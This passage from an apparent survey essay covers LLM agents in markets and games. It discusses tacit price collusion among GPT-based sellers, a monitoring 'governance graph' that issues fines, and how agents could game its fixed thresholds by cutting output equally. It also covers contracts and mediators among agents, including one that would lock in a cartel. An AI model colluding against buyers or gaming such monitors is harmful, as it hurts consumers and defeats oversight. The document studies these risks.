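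If the instructions are complete, however, the principal hardly needs a language model. A few lines of ordinary code can submit a stated value or ranking without shading a bid or losing track of the rules. People will want LLM agents mainly when they have not worked out their own preferences in detail, and a strategy-proof mechanism then guarantees only that the agent has no reason to misstate its guess about those preferences.

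## Pricing agents that learn to collude, and rules meant to stop them

The bidders in the main auction experiments bid once and saw no earlier results. Sellers in an ordinary market compete repeatedly, see what their rivals do and can respond. Repetition can sustain both cooperation that a designer wants and high prices that hurt buyers. The equilibrium objection is strongest here, because competition and collusion can both be equilibria of the same market, and learning agents may settle on collusion.

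### One market, many equilibria

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to make in each period. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed it in 1838. The price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If the rival makes r units, a firm that makes q units earns q × (90 − r − q), which is largest when q = (90 − r)/2. Each firm's output is the best reply to the other's only when both make 30 units. The price is then 40, and each firm earns 900.

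The firms can earn more by restricting output together. If each produces 22.5, the price rises to 55 and each earns 1,012.5. The firms gain 225 between them, but consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by 787.5.

This collusion fails in a market that opens only once, because a firm whose rival makes 22.5 can make 33.75 and earn about 1,139 instead of 1,012.5. In a repeated market, the rival can punish cheating by making 30 in every later period. Let γ again be the discount factor, the weight on next period's payoffs. Colluding for good is worth 1,012.5/(1 − γ), and cheating is worth 1,139 + 900γ/(1 − γ). Collusion is therefore stable when γ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. Firms that adjust their output or prices every day have a discount factor very close to 1, well above this threshold.

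Two firms can also collude partially. If each produces 25 units, each earns 1,000, and this arrangement is stable when γ is at least 0.36. Whenever full collusion is stable, so is any arrangement in which both firms produce the same amount between 22.5 and 30, and the market's rules don't determine which of these outcomes occurs.

### Programs that learned by trial and error

Emilio Calvano and three colleagues studied pricing agents in 2020 using Q-learning, an older machine-learning method. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of the long-run payoff of each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and corrects its estimates from the results. Nobody told the programs to collude, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other cut its own, then gradually raised it again over several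 periods, much as a cartel punishes a member that cheats.

Later work disputed how much this meant for real markets. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) summarises the objections that such programs need long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin suggested in 2023 that some programs may charge high prices only because they explore too little to discover that a lower price would earn more. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that outcomes can change substantially if the programs know that lower prices bring more sales.

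These doubts matter because the two explanations call for different remedies. If threats hold prices up, a designer has to change the incentives. If the programs have merely failed to find a more profitable price, they aren't playing an equilibrium, and more capable software might compete without any new rule.

In 2022, Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz reported a similar problem in auctions. Their Q-learning bidders learned to bid well below their values in repeated first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions, even though second-price auctions are easier to rig in theory. Suppose two bidders who both value an item at 10 take turns winning, with one bidding 10 and the other bidding 0. In a second-price auction, the winner pays nothing, and the loser can't gain by outbidding because the price would then be 10. In a first-price auction, the winner has to bid close to 0 to make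 about the same profit, so the loser can win by bidding slightly more.

Taking turns requires coordination that these programs did not achieve, whereas an honest bid in a second-price auction does well whatever the others bid. A repeated auction still has other equilibria even if honest bidding is the dominant strategy in each single auction, but learning programs do seem able to find that strategy.

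### Language models as sellers

Language models are already trained, so the objection about long training does not apply to them. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent received the recent prices of both firms, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. The agents were not told the demand curve or that the rival was a program, and they could communicate only through their prices. Their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

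The researchers compared two versions of the prompt in 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other mentioned that a price below the competitor's usually brings more sales. With costs scaled to 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Agents with the undercutting prompt charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the two. Those with the profitability prompt charged more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their profits came close to the monopoly level. They already had the information about undercutting that the other prompt supplied. When the researchers asked such agents whether a lower price would usually bring more sales, they answered yes every time.

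To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with one of these sentences and erased its other notes. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. Text expressing fear of a price war therefore had some effect on prices, but too little to explain most of the gap.

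Collusion persisted when the researchers repeated the profitability prompt in February 2026 with a more capable model, GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. Average profit was 27.2, lower than with GPT-4 but well above the competitive level of 22.3. The monopoly level was 33.8. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a separate experiment, with ten runs of two equally patient language-model agents. Prices settled in every run, after 195 rounds on average, at about $1.80. In one run, the agents tried prices from $1.80 to $5.00 before they converged.

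High prices alone don't show that the agents were in a collusive equilibrium. In the GPT-4 experiment, when one firm's price was a dollar lower, its rival's next price was about 10 cents lower under the profitability prompt and 2 cents lower under the undercutting prompt. This punishment is mild compared with the permanent one in the worked example. When Fish and colleagues paired the two prompts, both agents still priced above the competitive level, but the one with the undercutting prompt earned more. A firm that noticed this might change its prompt, and the experiment doesn't establish whether prices would stay high if firms chose their prompts strategically.

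The agents also did not respond to impatience as the theory predicts. A lower discount factor should make collusion harder, so the researchers told agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to include discussion of price wars. The researchers did not specify how much better earlier profit was, and a mild preference would leave collusion stable. Even so, the discount factor would have been little help to a designer trying to predict how these agents would behave.

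The same sensitivity to wording appeared in repeated first-price auctions with two GPT-4 bidders who valued the item equally. In the one-round equilibrium, both bid their full value and earn nothing. Bidders earned 11.5% of the item's value on average when their prompt pointed out that lower winning bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% when it pointed out that higher bids win more often. Both statements are true, and a seller could not see which one a bidder's owner had written.

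These are simulations with two firms and simple demand. Evidence from actual markets is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jonathan Adams and colleagues in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That could reflect weaker competition, or just software that is better at judging what each customer will pay.

### Why competition law fits poorly

Competition law in the United States and the European Union prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices or restrict output. It generally allows firms to keep prices high by watching and reacting to one another, which economists call tacit collusion. This is difficult to prohibit because a court could hardly order a firm to ignore its competitors' prices.

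A prosecutor would find nothing that looks like an agreement between the agents in these pricing experiments. They exchanged no messages and were instructed only to seek profit. The economist Timo Klein warned in 2020 that firms might not even know what strategy their algorithm had learned. Asking the model would not help much either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not.

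Recent enforcement has focused on cases with a clearer link between the firms. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage over its use of competing landlords' private data in software that recommends rents to them. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing algorithms that competitors share, but a violation still requires an agreement or coercion. Two firms that separately ask a language model for more profit are a harder case. A senior Justice Department official said in May 2026 that "The model did it" is no defence of a firm's compliance programme. That statement puts pressure on firms to understand their software, but it doesn't make tacit collusion illegal.

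Legislators could penalise prices above the competitive level instead of prohibiting agreements between firms. A regulator would then have to know that level. Researchers can calculate it in a simulation because they wrote the demand curve, but a real regulator would have to estimate demand and costs, and every firm would have reason to misreport its costs.

### The governance graph

One proposal penalizes patterns that anyone can observe in the market, so no one has to search for an agreement. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) call it a governance graph, a published chart of the standings an agent can have, such as "warned" or "fined", and the events that move an agent from one to another. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built one for a Cournot market in a companion paper.

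A public file, the manifest, contains the graph and the rules. Each rule specifies who it applies to, what they must do, under what conditions, and what happens if they don't. Pierucci and colleagues borrow this format from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. They put the most emphasis on the consequence for breaking a rule, which is missing when a prompt only instructs an agent not to collude.

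In the version for the Cournot market, a firm starts as Active and can become Warned, Fined or Suspended. Each round works as follows:

1. Both firms receive a notice with their current standing, the kinds of conduct under watch and the way to recover. They then choose how much to make.
2. A program called the Oracle checks the public record for four signals: firms changing output sharply in the same direction, their outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
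3. If the signals cross the thresholds, the Oracle opens a case. An Active firm gets a warning, which costs nothing. If the pattern continues, the firm loses 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200. The last resort is suspension, during which the firm cannot produce.
4. A second program, the Controller, checks that the manifest allows the penalty, applies it and records it in a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones.
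5. Firms can recover. Warnings and suspensions expire. Two clean rounds earn a fined firm a credit, which it can spend to reduce its fine by one level, as long as the market is no longer too concentrated.

Suspending a firm is an odd penalty in a market with two firms, because it leaves the other with a monopoly. In the worked example, a monopolist would make 45 units and charge 55, as the cartel did.

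### Testing the graph

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the graph in a market adapted from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Two firms each make the same two products, and each firm makes a different one more cheaply than its rival. In the original experiment, firms run by language models divided the market, each concentrating on the product it made more cheaply, although they could not communicate and had not been told to divide it.

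The new experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules beyond the market itself. In the second, each prompt prohibited collusion, market division and output restriction, and warned that somebody might be monitoring the firm. In the third, the governance graph was in force. Each firm ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs in each condition. The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4, according to how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their levels in the one-round equilibrium.

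| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Combined profit of both firms | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph had a large effect on the average grade, lowering it by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules and 1.21 compared with the prohibition. The grade fell in all six pairings. The written prohibition had no consistent effect. It lowered the average grade for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. Pairing different models made little difference, so buyers could not count on a variety of models among sellers to keep markets competitive.

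The fines may not account for the whole effect. Each firm also received notices that gave its current status, advised it to diversify across products and counted its clean rounds. The written prohibition also ruled out specialisation, but it gave no feedback. No condition included the notices without the fines, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of repeated, specific advice.

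The enforcement record also looks unlike textbook deterrence, in which a sufficient fine prevents violations and so is never paid. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one penalty. Many of the agents evidently responded to penalties only after receiving them, or kept paying. At round 25, one GPT-5 Mini firm was losing all of its profit and still had no clean rounds. The fines themselves account for part of the fall in combined profit, so that fall doesn't measure how much more competitive the market became.

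A deeper problem is that the grade measures specialisation and concentration, which are imperfect signs of harm to buyers. The Oracle penalises them too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that firms in the earlier experiment often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. In this market, the price of a product is 100 minus half its total output. In the one-round equilibrium, 73.3 units of each product are on sale at a price of about 63. If the two firms specialise in different products and each splits its output 80 to 5, 85 units of each product are on sale at 57.50. Buyers pay less than under competition and the firms earn slightly less, yet the grading system would classify this as severe collusion.

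The measures can also miss a real cartel. In the worked example with one product, each firm has half the market whether they compete and make 30 units each or collude and make 22.5, so concentration and the similarity of their outputs are the same in both cases. The Oracle might detect the round in which both firms cut production, but after that its signals would be the same as under competition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. Here, firms could do so simply by cutting output equally.

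### How large a fine has to be

In the worked example, each firm in the cartel earns 112.5 more per period than it would under competition. Suppose a regulator could detect the collusion with probability p in each period and impose a fine F. Collusion would then pay less than competition once pF exceeded 112.5. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the same reasoning to choose what the graph must achieve.

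With a one-in-two chance of detection, the fine has to exceed 225 to deter collusion. With a one-in-ten chance, it has to exceed 1,125, more than the firm's entire profit for the period. Under the percentages in the experiment, the lowest fine would take about 354 from a colluding firm and deter it if the chance of detection were above 32%. The highest would take the firm's entire profit of 1,012.5 and work only if the chance were above one in nine. Below that, a regulator would have to improve monitoring, fine firms more than they earned that period, or rely on suspension.

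A smaller fine can sometimes be enough, because it only has to make cheating on the cartel more attractive than staying in it. Suppose γ is 0.7 and a firm that cheats escapes the fine. Full collusion then breaks down once the expected fine passes about 41 per period. But the firms could instead settle on 25 units each, a less profitable form of collusion that lasts until the expected fine passes about 53. A fine set just high enough to end full collusion could therefore leave the firms colluding in this weaker form.

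### Mechanism design extended, and the question of who watches

Pierucci and colleagues present their framework as mechanism design and claim that a good institution makes compliance each agent's dominant strategy. Their proof shows only that a large enough sanction makes it unprofitable for one agent to deviate when everyone else complies. That makes compliance a Nash equilibrium, but competition in the Cournot market was already one before anyone proposed a fine. The designer's problem was the other equilibria. Requiring pF to exceed 112.5 addresses that problem directly, because the cartel's members then do worse than they would under competition.

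The graph is best understood as an extension of mechanism design. It still works by changing payoffs, but the designer doesn't have to write the market from scratch or know which equilibrium the agents will play. Warnings and ways back make sense for agents that learn from what happens to them. Perfectly rational agents wouldn't need them, because they would calculate the expected fine at the start and never collude. The designer has to rely on trial and error instead of proof. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues screened several candidate institutions and fixed one before collecting the reported results. This approach is sound, but it supports conclusions only about markets and models like those they tried.

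Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a designer needs to check a governance graph only once, however many agents it covers, because the sanctions do not depend on the agents' internal workings. This is too optimistic, because the sanction needed to deter collusion depends on how much the agents can gain from it and how well they can hide it, and both may change when a more capable model enters the market.

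Their framework is vague about who would hold the power to monitor and punish. It mentions human regulators who watch dashboards and artificial monitors that raise alerts. A public manifest and a permanent log would let outsiders see whether the operator had followed its own rules, but would not settle who writes the rules, who may change the thresholds, where the fines go, or how a firm appeals against a false alarm. In the experiment, the researchers held all these powers, and the firms had no way to leave, complain or sue.

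A public regulator would have the legal authority to impose fines, but it would need timely data from every seller and a law that lets it punish conduct without an agreement. An online marketplace is better placed to run the Oracle because it already has the data and can suspend a seller at once, but it has a conflict of interest. In the worked example, sales revenue is 2,400 under competition and 2,475 under collusion, so a marketplace that takes a 10% commission earns 240 if it stops the cartel and 247.50 if it doesn't. Buyers might eventually go elsewhere, but until they do, the marketplace earns more when the Oracle fails. The antitrust case against Google's advertising exchange involves the same kind of conflict.

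## Contracts and mediators added to an existing conflict

The governance graph needed an operator who could impose fines. Many conflicts have no such operator, and a designer can't ban the harmful moves or start over with new rules. The clean-slate objection should be strongest in these cases. Some game theorists have studied what a designer can still achieve by adding to a game while leaving the original moves in place.

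### Changing a game instead of writing one

An outsider can sometimes change how people play just by making promises. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outsider who can promise the players money if particular outcomes occur, but can't write new rules, prohibit a move or make anyone pay. In the paper's example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent that is alone in its choice gets 6 from the fast provider or 4 from the slow one. If both choose the same provider, each gets half of that amount.

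The outsider wants the agents to choose different providers. It promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent now does better with the fast provider whether the second chooses fast (13 rather than 4) or slow (6 rather than 2). The second does better with the slow provider whether the first chooses fast (4 rather than 3) or slow (12 rather than 6). The first agent therefore chooses the fast provider and the second the slow one, and the outsider pays nothing because neither promise's condition is met.

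The promises cost nothing because splitting up was already an equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the price of securing an outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by changing their own action while the others kept to it, which is zero exactly when the outcome is an equilibrium. A trusted outsider can therefore determine which equilibrium the players choose without paying anything. Mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the outsider would have to pay the players every time they cooperated.

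Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoopEval* that their mechanisms modify a given game, whereas mechanism design usually creates one "from scratch". They consider only mechanisms that leave players every option they had in the original game and bring in no outside money or other new value, so any payment to one player has to come from another.

### A contract and a mediator for the Prisoner's Dilemma

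In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player can gain 1 by defecting when the other cooperates, so the outsider in the previous example would have to pay 2 in total to secure mutual cooperation.

The players don't need the outsider if they sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2. If the other player cooperates, defecting now earns 3 − 2 = 1 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating is now a dominant strategy, and when both players cooperate, neither pays the other. Any payment above 1 has the same effect.

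A mediator can help without payments. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and that if only one delegates, it will defect for that player. The table shows a player's payoff for each pair of choices.

| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

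If the other player delegates, delegating is the best reply, so there is an equilibrium in which both delegate and both get 2. Delegating is also never worse than defecting, because the mediator defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone.

Many plausible additions to the Prisoner's Dilemma don't lead to cooperation. Defecting remains dominant if the players can only talk beforehand, if one player commits to a move first, or if a third party recommends moves that nobody has to follow. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players also won't reach cooperation if each can commit to side payments without the other's consent. Later designs added payments in smaller steps or required every player to accept the contract before it took effect.

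Economists studied contracts of this kind earlier, and *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applied them to programs that learn from rewards by trial and error. In the paper's basic setting, one agent proposes a contract and the others accept or refuse it. The paper proves that if the available contracts are varied enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest total payoff. A subgame perfect equilibrium is one that doesn't depend on threats a player would rather not carry out. The result is unusually strong because it rules out any equilibrium of this kind with a lower total payoff.

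However, the proposer can take the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it can offer a contract that makes both players cooperate and charges the other player a fee of 1. The total payoff is then as high as it can be, but the proposer gets 3 and the other player gets 1, no more than it would get by refusing. The guarantee fails if two or more agents can make proposals.

### Repetition and reputation

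Players who meet again may not need a contract or a mediator, because the threat of permanent defection can keep them cooperating. The chance of another round serves as the discount factor described earlier, and with these payoffs it must be at least one half. Tewolde and colleagues set it at 80%. The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would defect in that round, which would leave no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

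Reputation extends this to players who keep changing partners. Suppose Ruth defects against Sam. They may never meet again, but Ruth's next partner, Tess, can see Ruth's record and defect against her. But in the following round, Tess's new partner sees that Tess defected. If he can't see that she was punishing Ruth, he may punish her as well.

A fuller record solves this problem in theory. Under a rule known as standing, everyone starts as good, and players become bad only if they defect when all their partners are good, so Tess stays good. Applying the rule requires information about partners' partners, and about their partners in turn. Tewolde and colleagues tested one system that showed only a partner's own recent history and another that also showed the histories of earlier partners.

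Both repetition and reputation can fail abruptly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which news of a defection spreads through a social network and other players then defect against the culprit. As conditions in the model gradually change, the largest group that can sustain cooperation drops suddenly from everybody to nobody. They also give nuclear war as an example of a conflict that happens only once.

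### One theorem for all four

Tewolde and colleagues prove that, for any game with a Nash equilibrium and any outcome that every player prefers to it, adding a contract or a mediator lets the players get the payoffs of the preferred outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition, and reputation with the fuller record, also allow this if the game is likely enough to continue. For the simpler record, they prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that players would not want to carry out.

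Each proof has the same structure. All players plan to play the better outcome and return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. The mediator, for instance, plays the better outcome if all players delegate and the old equilibrium if some do not. The contract makes every player who cooperates eligible for a large payment from each of the others, and these payments cancel out when all cooperate.

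Universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four additions, so the theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. If the other player will refuse the contract, signing it changes nothing. A player facing someone sure to defect gets a payoff of 1 with or without the mediator, and gains nothing by cooperating in a repeated game. The equilibrium objection therefore applies to additions as well as to games written from scratch.

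The equilibrium objection applies less strongly to contracts and mediators than to repeated games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who signs the contract or delegates to the mediator loses nothing if the other player doesn't do the same, so universal defection persists only if players pass up a risk-free chance of a better outcome. In a repeated game, a player who cooperates first and meets a defector loses 1 point.

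### The experiment

Researchers had already tried contracts with language models in 2023 and 2024, but Tewolde and colleagues were the first to compare different kinds of addition, and the first to give language models a mediator. They used six entrants: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without extended reasoning. The models date from 2024 and 2025. They played four games:

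- The Prisoner's Dilemma described above.
- A public goods game, in which three players each decide whether to put one unit into a pool. The pool grows by half and is divided equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own unit.
- The Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they name the same price, both receive it. Otherwise the cheaper seller receives its price plus 2, and the other receives the cheaper price minus 2. Naming one less than the other seller always pays, until both are at 2.
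- A trust game, in which an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business that will quadruple it, and the business decides whether to share the proceeds.

The models played in every combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points. To discourage the models from recalling textbook answers, they left out the names of the games and labelled the moves with codes. This didn't always work. In one published example, Gemini identifies "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma".

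The models wrote the contracts and mediators themselves. Each player proposed one, and then all the players approved as many proposals as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. A mediator's plan stated which move the mediator would make for each possible number of delegating players. A contract stated what a player would receive from or pay to the others for each move, and it took effect only if every player signed.

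The table gives the models' average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Addition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not calculated |
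| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an added mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. With a contract, the models got four fifths of the way to full cooperation on average. Their written reasoning suggests that they cooperated for selfish reasons, since the most common justifications were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium.

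The last column comes from a calculation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. All six models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, the models that earn more gain share from the rest, which changes the mix of partners each model meets and therefore its payoff. Without repetition, mediators or contracts, this process removes the remaining cooperators. With any one of them, it removes the models that defect or misunderstand the rules, and cooperation becomes almost universal.

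This is encouraging for designers who worry that competition will make agents more ruthless. But the calculation reuses payoffs from games the models had already played, and it doesn't account for models learning or finding new ways to cheat. It also assumes that users can see which model earns the most and can switch freely.

### Why additions that are equal in theory differed in practice

Contracts and mediators leave agents with decisions of very different difficulty. Once a good contract is in force, cooperating is the dominant strategy, and the models usually play dominant strategies well, as they did in the second-price auctions. Their reasoning was simplest at this stage. Writing the contract is harder, but the group needs only one good proposal. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all the players signed the winning contract even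 more often.

The models wrote better contracts for some games than for others. Their proposals made cooperation a dominant strategy, allowing for ties, 94% of the time in the public goods game and 81% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the trust game, the rate was between 50% and 67% for every model except Claude, which reached 83%. These lower rates may be why contracts did worse than repetition in that game.

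Mediators gave weaker models more chances to make mistakes. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was dominant but still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". One player who doesn't delegate does particular damage in the public goods game, because when only two of the three players contribute, each contributor gets 1, the same as if nobody had contributed. A mediator can therefore make the players who delegate better off than under universal defection only if all three delegate.

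In the Traveler's Dilemma and the trust game, no mediator can make delegating dominant. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a seller's best price is 4 if the rival names 5, but 2 if the rival names 2. The mediator's plan has to set a single price for a seller who delegates alone, so that price can't be best in both cases. Delegating can still be an equilibrium, but each agent has to expect the other to delegate too.

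Repetition works only if an agent risks cooperating first. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, and cooperation is hard to start after that. Repetition worked much better in the two-player games with only two moves.

Reputation failed more thoroughly. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, the models other than Gemini free-rode or undercut in 50% to 100% of first rounds. They then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so the early defections spread. A reputation system only works if a good record earns better treatment, but these models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

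The models cooperated even less with the fuller record, although the theorem gives a stronger guarantee for that version. They may have lost track, because a prompt that sets out the histories of partners' partners is long and tangled. They also responded the wrong way to a higher chance of another round, which in theory should make cooperation easier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler record, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as that chance rose from 70% to 90%. The pricing agents in the previous section barely reacted to the discount factor.

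Contracts were not the best addition for every problem. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, so the players only need to trust each other enough to choose it. Both reputation systems brought payoffs close to the maximum. With contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B got about 3.5 out of 5, about the same as with no addition, perhaps because the procedure was too complicated for them.

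A contract can also leave a player worse off. Averages across players don't show this, because one player's loss is another's gain. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected. The margin of error is wide, at 0.62, but Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 in the same games, more than the 1.5 that each player gets from full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Selection mostly removes the problem by removing the partners that defect, but that does little for a principal whose agent has already signed away its earnings.

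### What contracts and mediators still need

These results answer part of the clean-slate objection, because a designer can make cooperation an equilibrium without writing the original game or taking away anyone's moves. But Tewolde and colleagues did write the games in their experiment, as short lists of moves and payoffs, and the models could choose only from the moves in the prompt. They couldn't bribe a voter, hide a move, or sign a contract and then refuse to pay. The experiment therefore tests whether an addition can repair a game in which everyone knows every possible move, but not whether it would still work if agents had moves outside that list.

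Enforcement is the largest gap. A program adjusted the scores according to the contract, so the agents could not break it, and the agents in Christoffersen and colleagues' work could not break theirs either. Outside a simulation, the parties could enforce a contract by putting money into an account that neither controls, or by going to court. A mediator needs enforcement too, even though no money moves. The players must not be able to take back a decision they have delegated, and the mediator must not be able to abandon its published plan.

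Payments also have to depend on something that others can observe. As with cartel fines, they have to be larger if cheating is harder to detect. If a lone defector is caught only half the time, the payment of 2 in the worked contract is no longer enough. Reputation also requires lasting identities, because a bad record doesn't deter an agent that can return under a new name.

The contract in the example also assumes that 2 points are worth the same to the player who pays them and the player who receives them. Money often comes close to this, but Tewolde and colleagues point out that some benefits don't transfer, such as an object's sentimental value to its owner. A mediator works better in such cases because it changes what the players do without transferring their possessions.

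Finally, the agents are supposed to care only about the points in the prompt. This assumption makes the games dilemmas, and it also makes contracts easy to write. No contract in the experiment had to cover more than four moves, while a real job involves more conduct than anyone can list. An agent that misjudges its principal's preferences could also sign a contract that is bad for that person.

A contract that helps the players can harm people outside the game. In the one-product market of the previous section, each firm could gain about 127 by cheating on the cartel. If both firms signed a contract requiring any firm that made more than 22.5 units to pay the other 130, neither could profit by cheating alone, even in a market that opened only once. The contract would solve the firms' social dilemma at the buyers' expense, a danger that Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge. A court would refuse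 to enforce such an agreement, but software could move the money automatically without a court.

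## When contracts cannot cover everything

The contracts in the previous section could cover every move a player had, but most real contracts cannot. A payment can depend only on something that the parties can describe when they sign and that a court or a program can confirm later. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves out actions or events that matter to the parties. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that incompleteness limits what any rules can achieve, and that AI agents must therefore care about one another's welfare. This is a strong claim because it is meant to hold even when the agents are rational and the designer gets the best available equilibrium.

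Economics offers several reasons why contracts are incomplete. Both parties may know something that neither can prove in court. A clause for an unlikely event may cost more to write than it is worth, and some events are too complicated to describe. Parties also leave terms vague on purpose to keep some discretion, or omit clauses that would be too expensive to enforce. LLM agents can draft clauses cheaply, so writing costs should matter less to them, but this doesn't help with facts that nobody can prove.

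### Effort that nobody can prove

Suppose the agents of two firms build software together. Each agent either delivers its half or withholds it, and anyone can check which. Each agent also chooses whether to test its work thoroughly or skimp on testing, and nobody else can establish which it did. The table shows the firms' profits if both agents deliver, with the row agent's firm first. The numbers come from a formula that Huang and colleagues use in their experiments.

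| | Partner tests | Partner skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | 16, 16 | 13, 18 |
| Agent skimps | 18, 13 | 12, 12 |

Without a contract, withholding is the dominant strategy under this formula, and each firm earns 4. A fine of 10 for failing to deliver removes the incentive to withhold. But no payment for delivery can make both agents test. If the partner tests, an agent earns 16 by testing and 18 by skimping. A reward for delivery adds the same amount to both figures, so skimping still earns 2 more.

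The resulting loss can be small. If the partner skimps, testing earns 13 and skimping earns 12, so there is an equilibrium in which one agent tests and the other skimps. The firms then earn 31 together, out of a possible 32. Without a contract they would earn 8, so the contract recovers 23 of the 24 points lost without one. The firms do worse if they can't settle who tests. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each tests with probability one third and the expected total is 28.

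A contract might also encourage testing indirectly. If a court could confirm the firms' combined profit, the contract could fine each firm 3 whenever the total fell below 32. A firm that skimped on testing while its partner tested would then earn 15 instead of 18, and testing would be a dominant strategy. Bengt Holmström analysed group penalties of this kind in 1982. Someone outside the group has to collect the fines, and in practice the firms would also be fined when bad luck pushed their profit below the threshold.

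### The theorem and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues' model covers unforeseen events as well as hidden effort. The world can be in one of several states, and the best combination of actions may differ between them. A mechanism's rules can depend only on which group of states the true one belongs to, so the same rules apply throughout that group. For example, if the terms of a delivery contract can't depend on whether speed or care matters that day, the contract has to require the same thing on both kinds of day.

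For a mechanism M, they define the cooperation gap as

Δ(M) = E[W\*(ω) − W(M, ω)],

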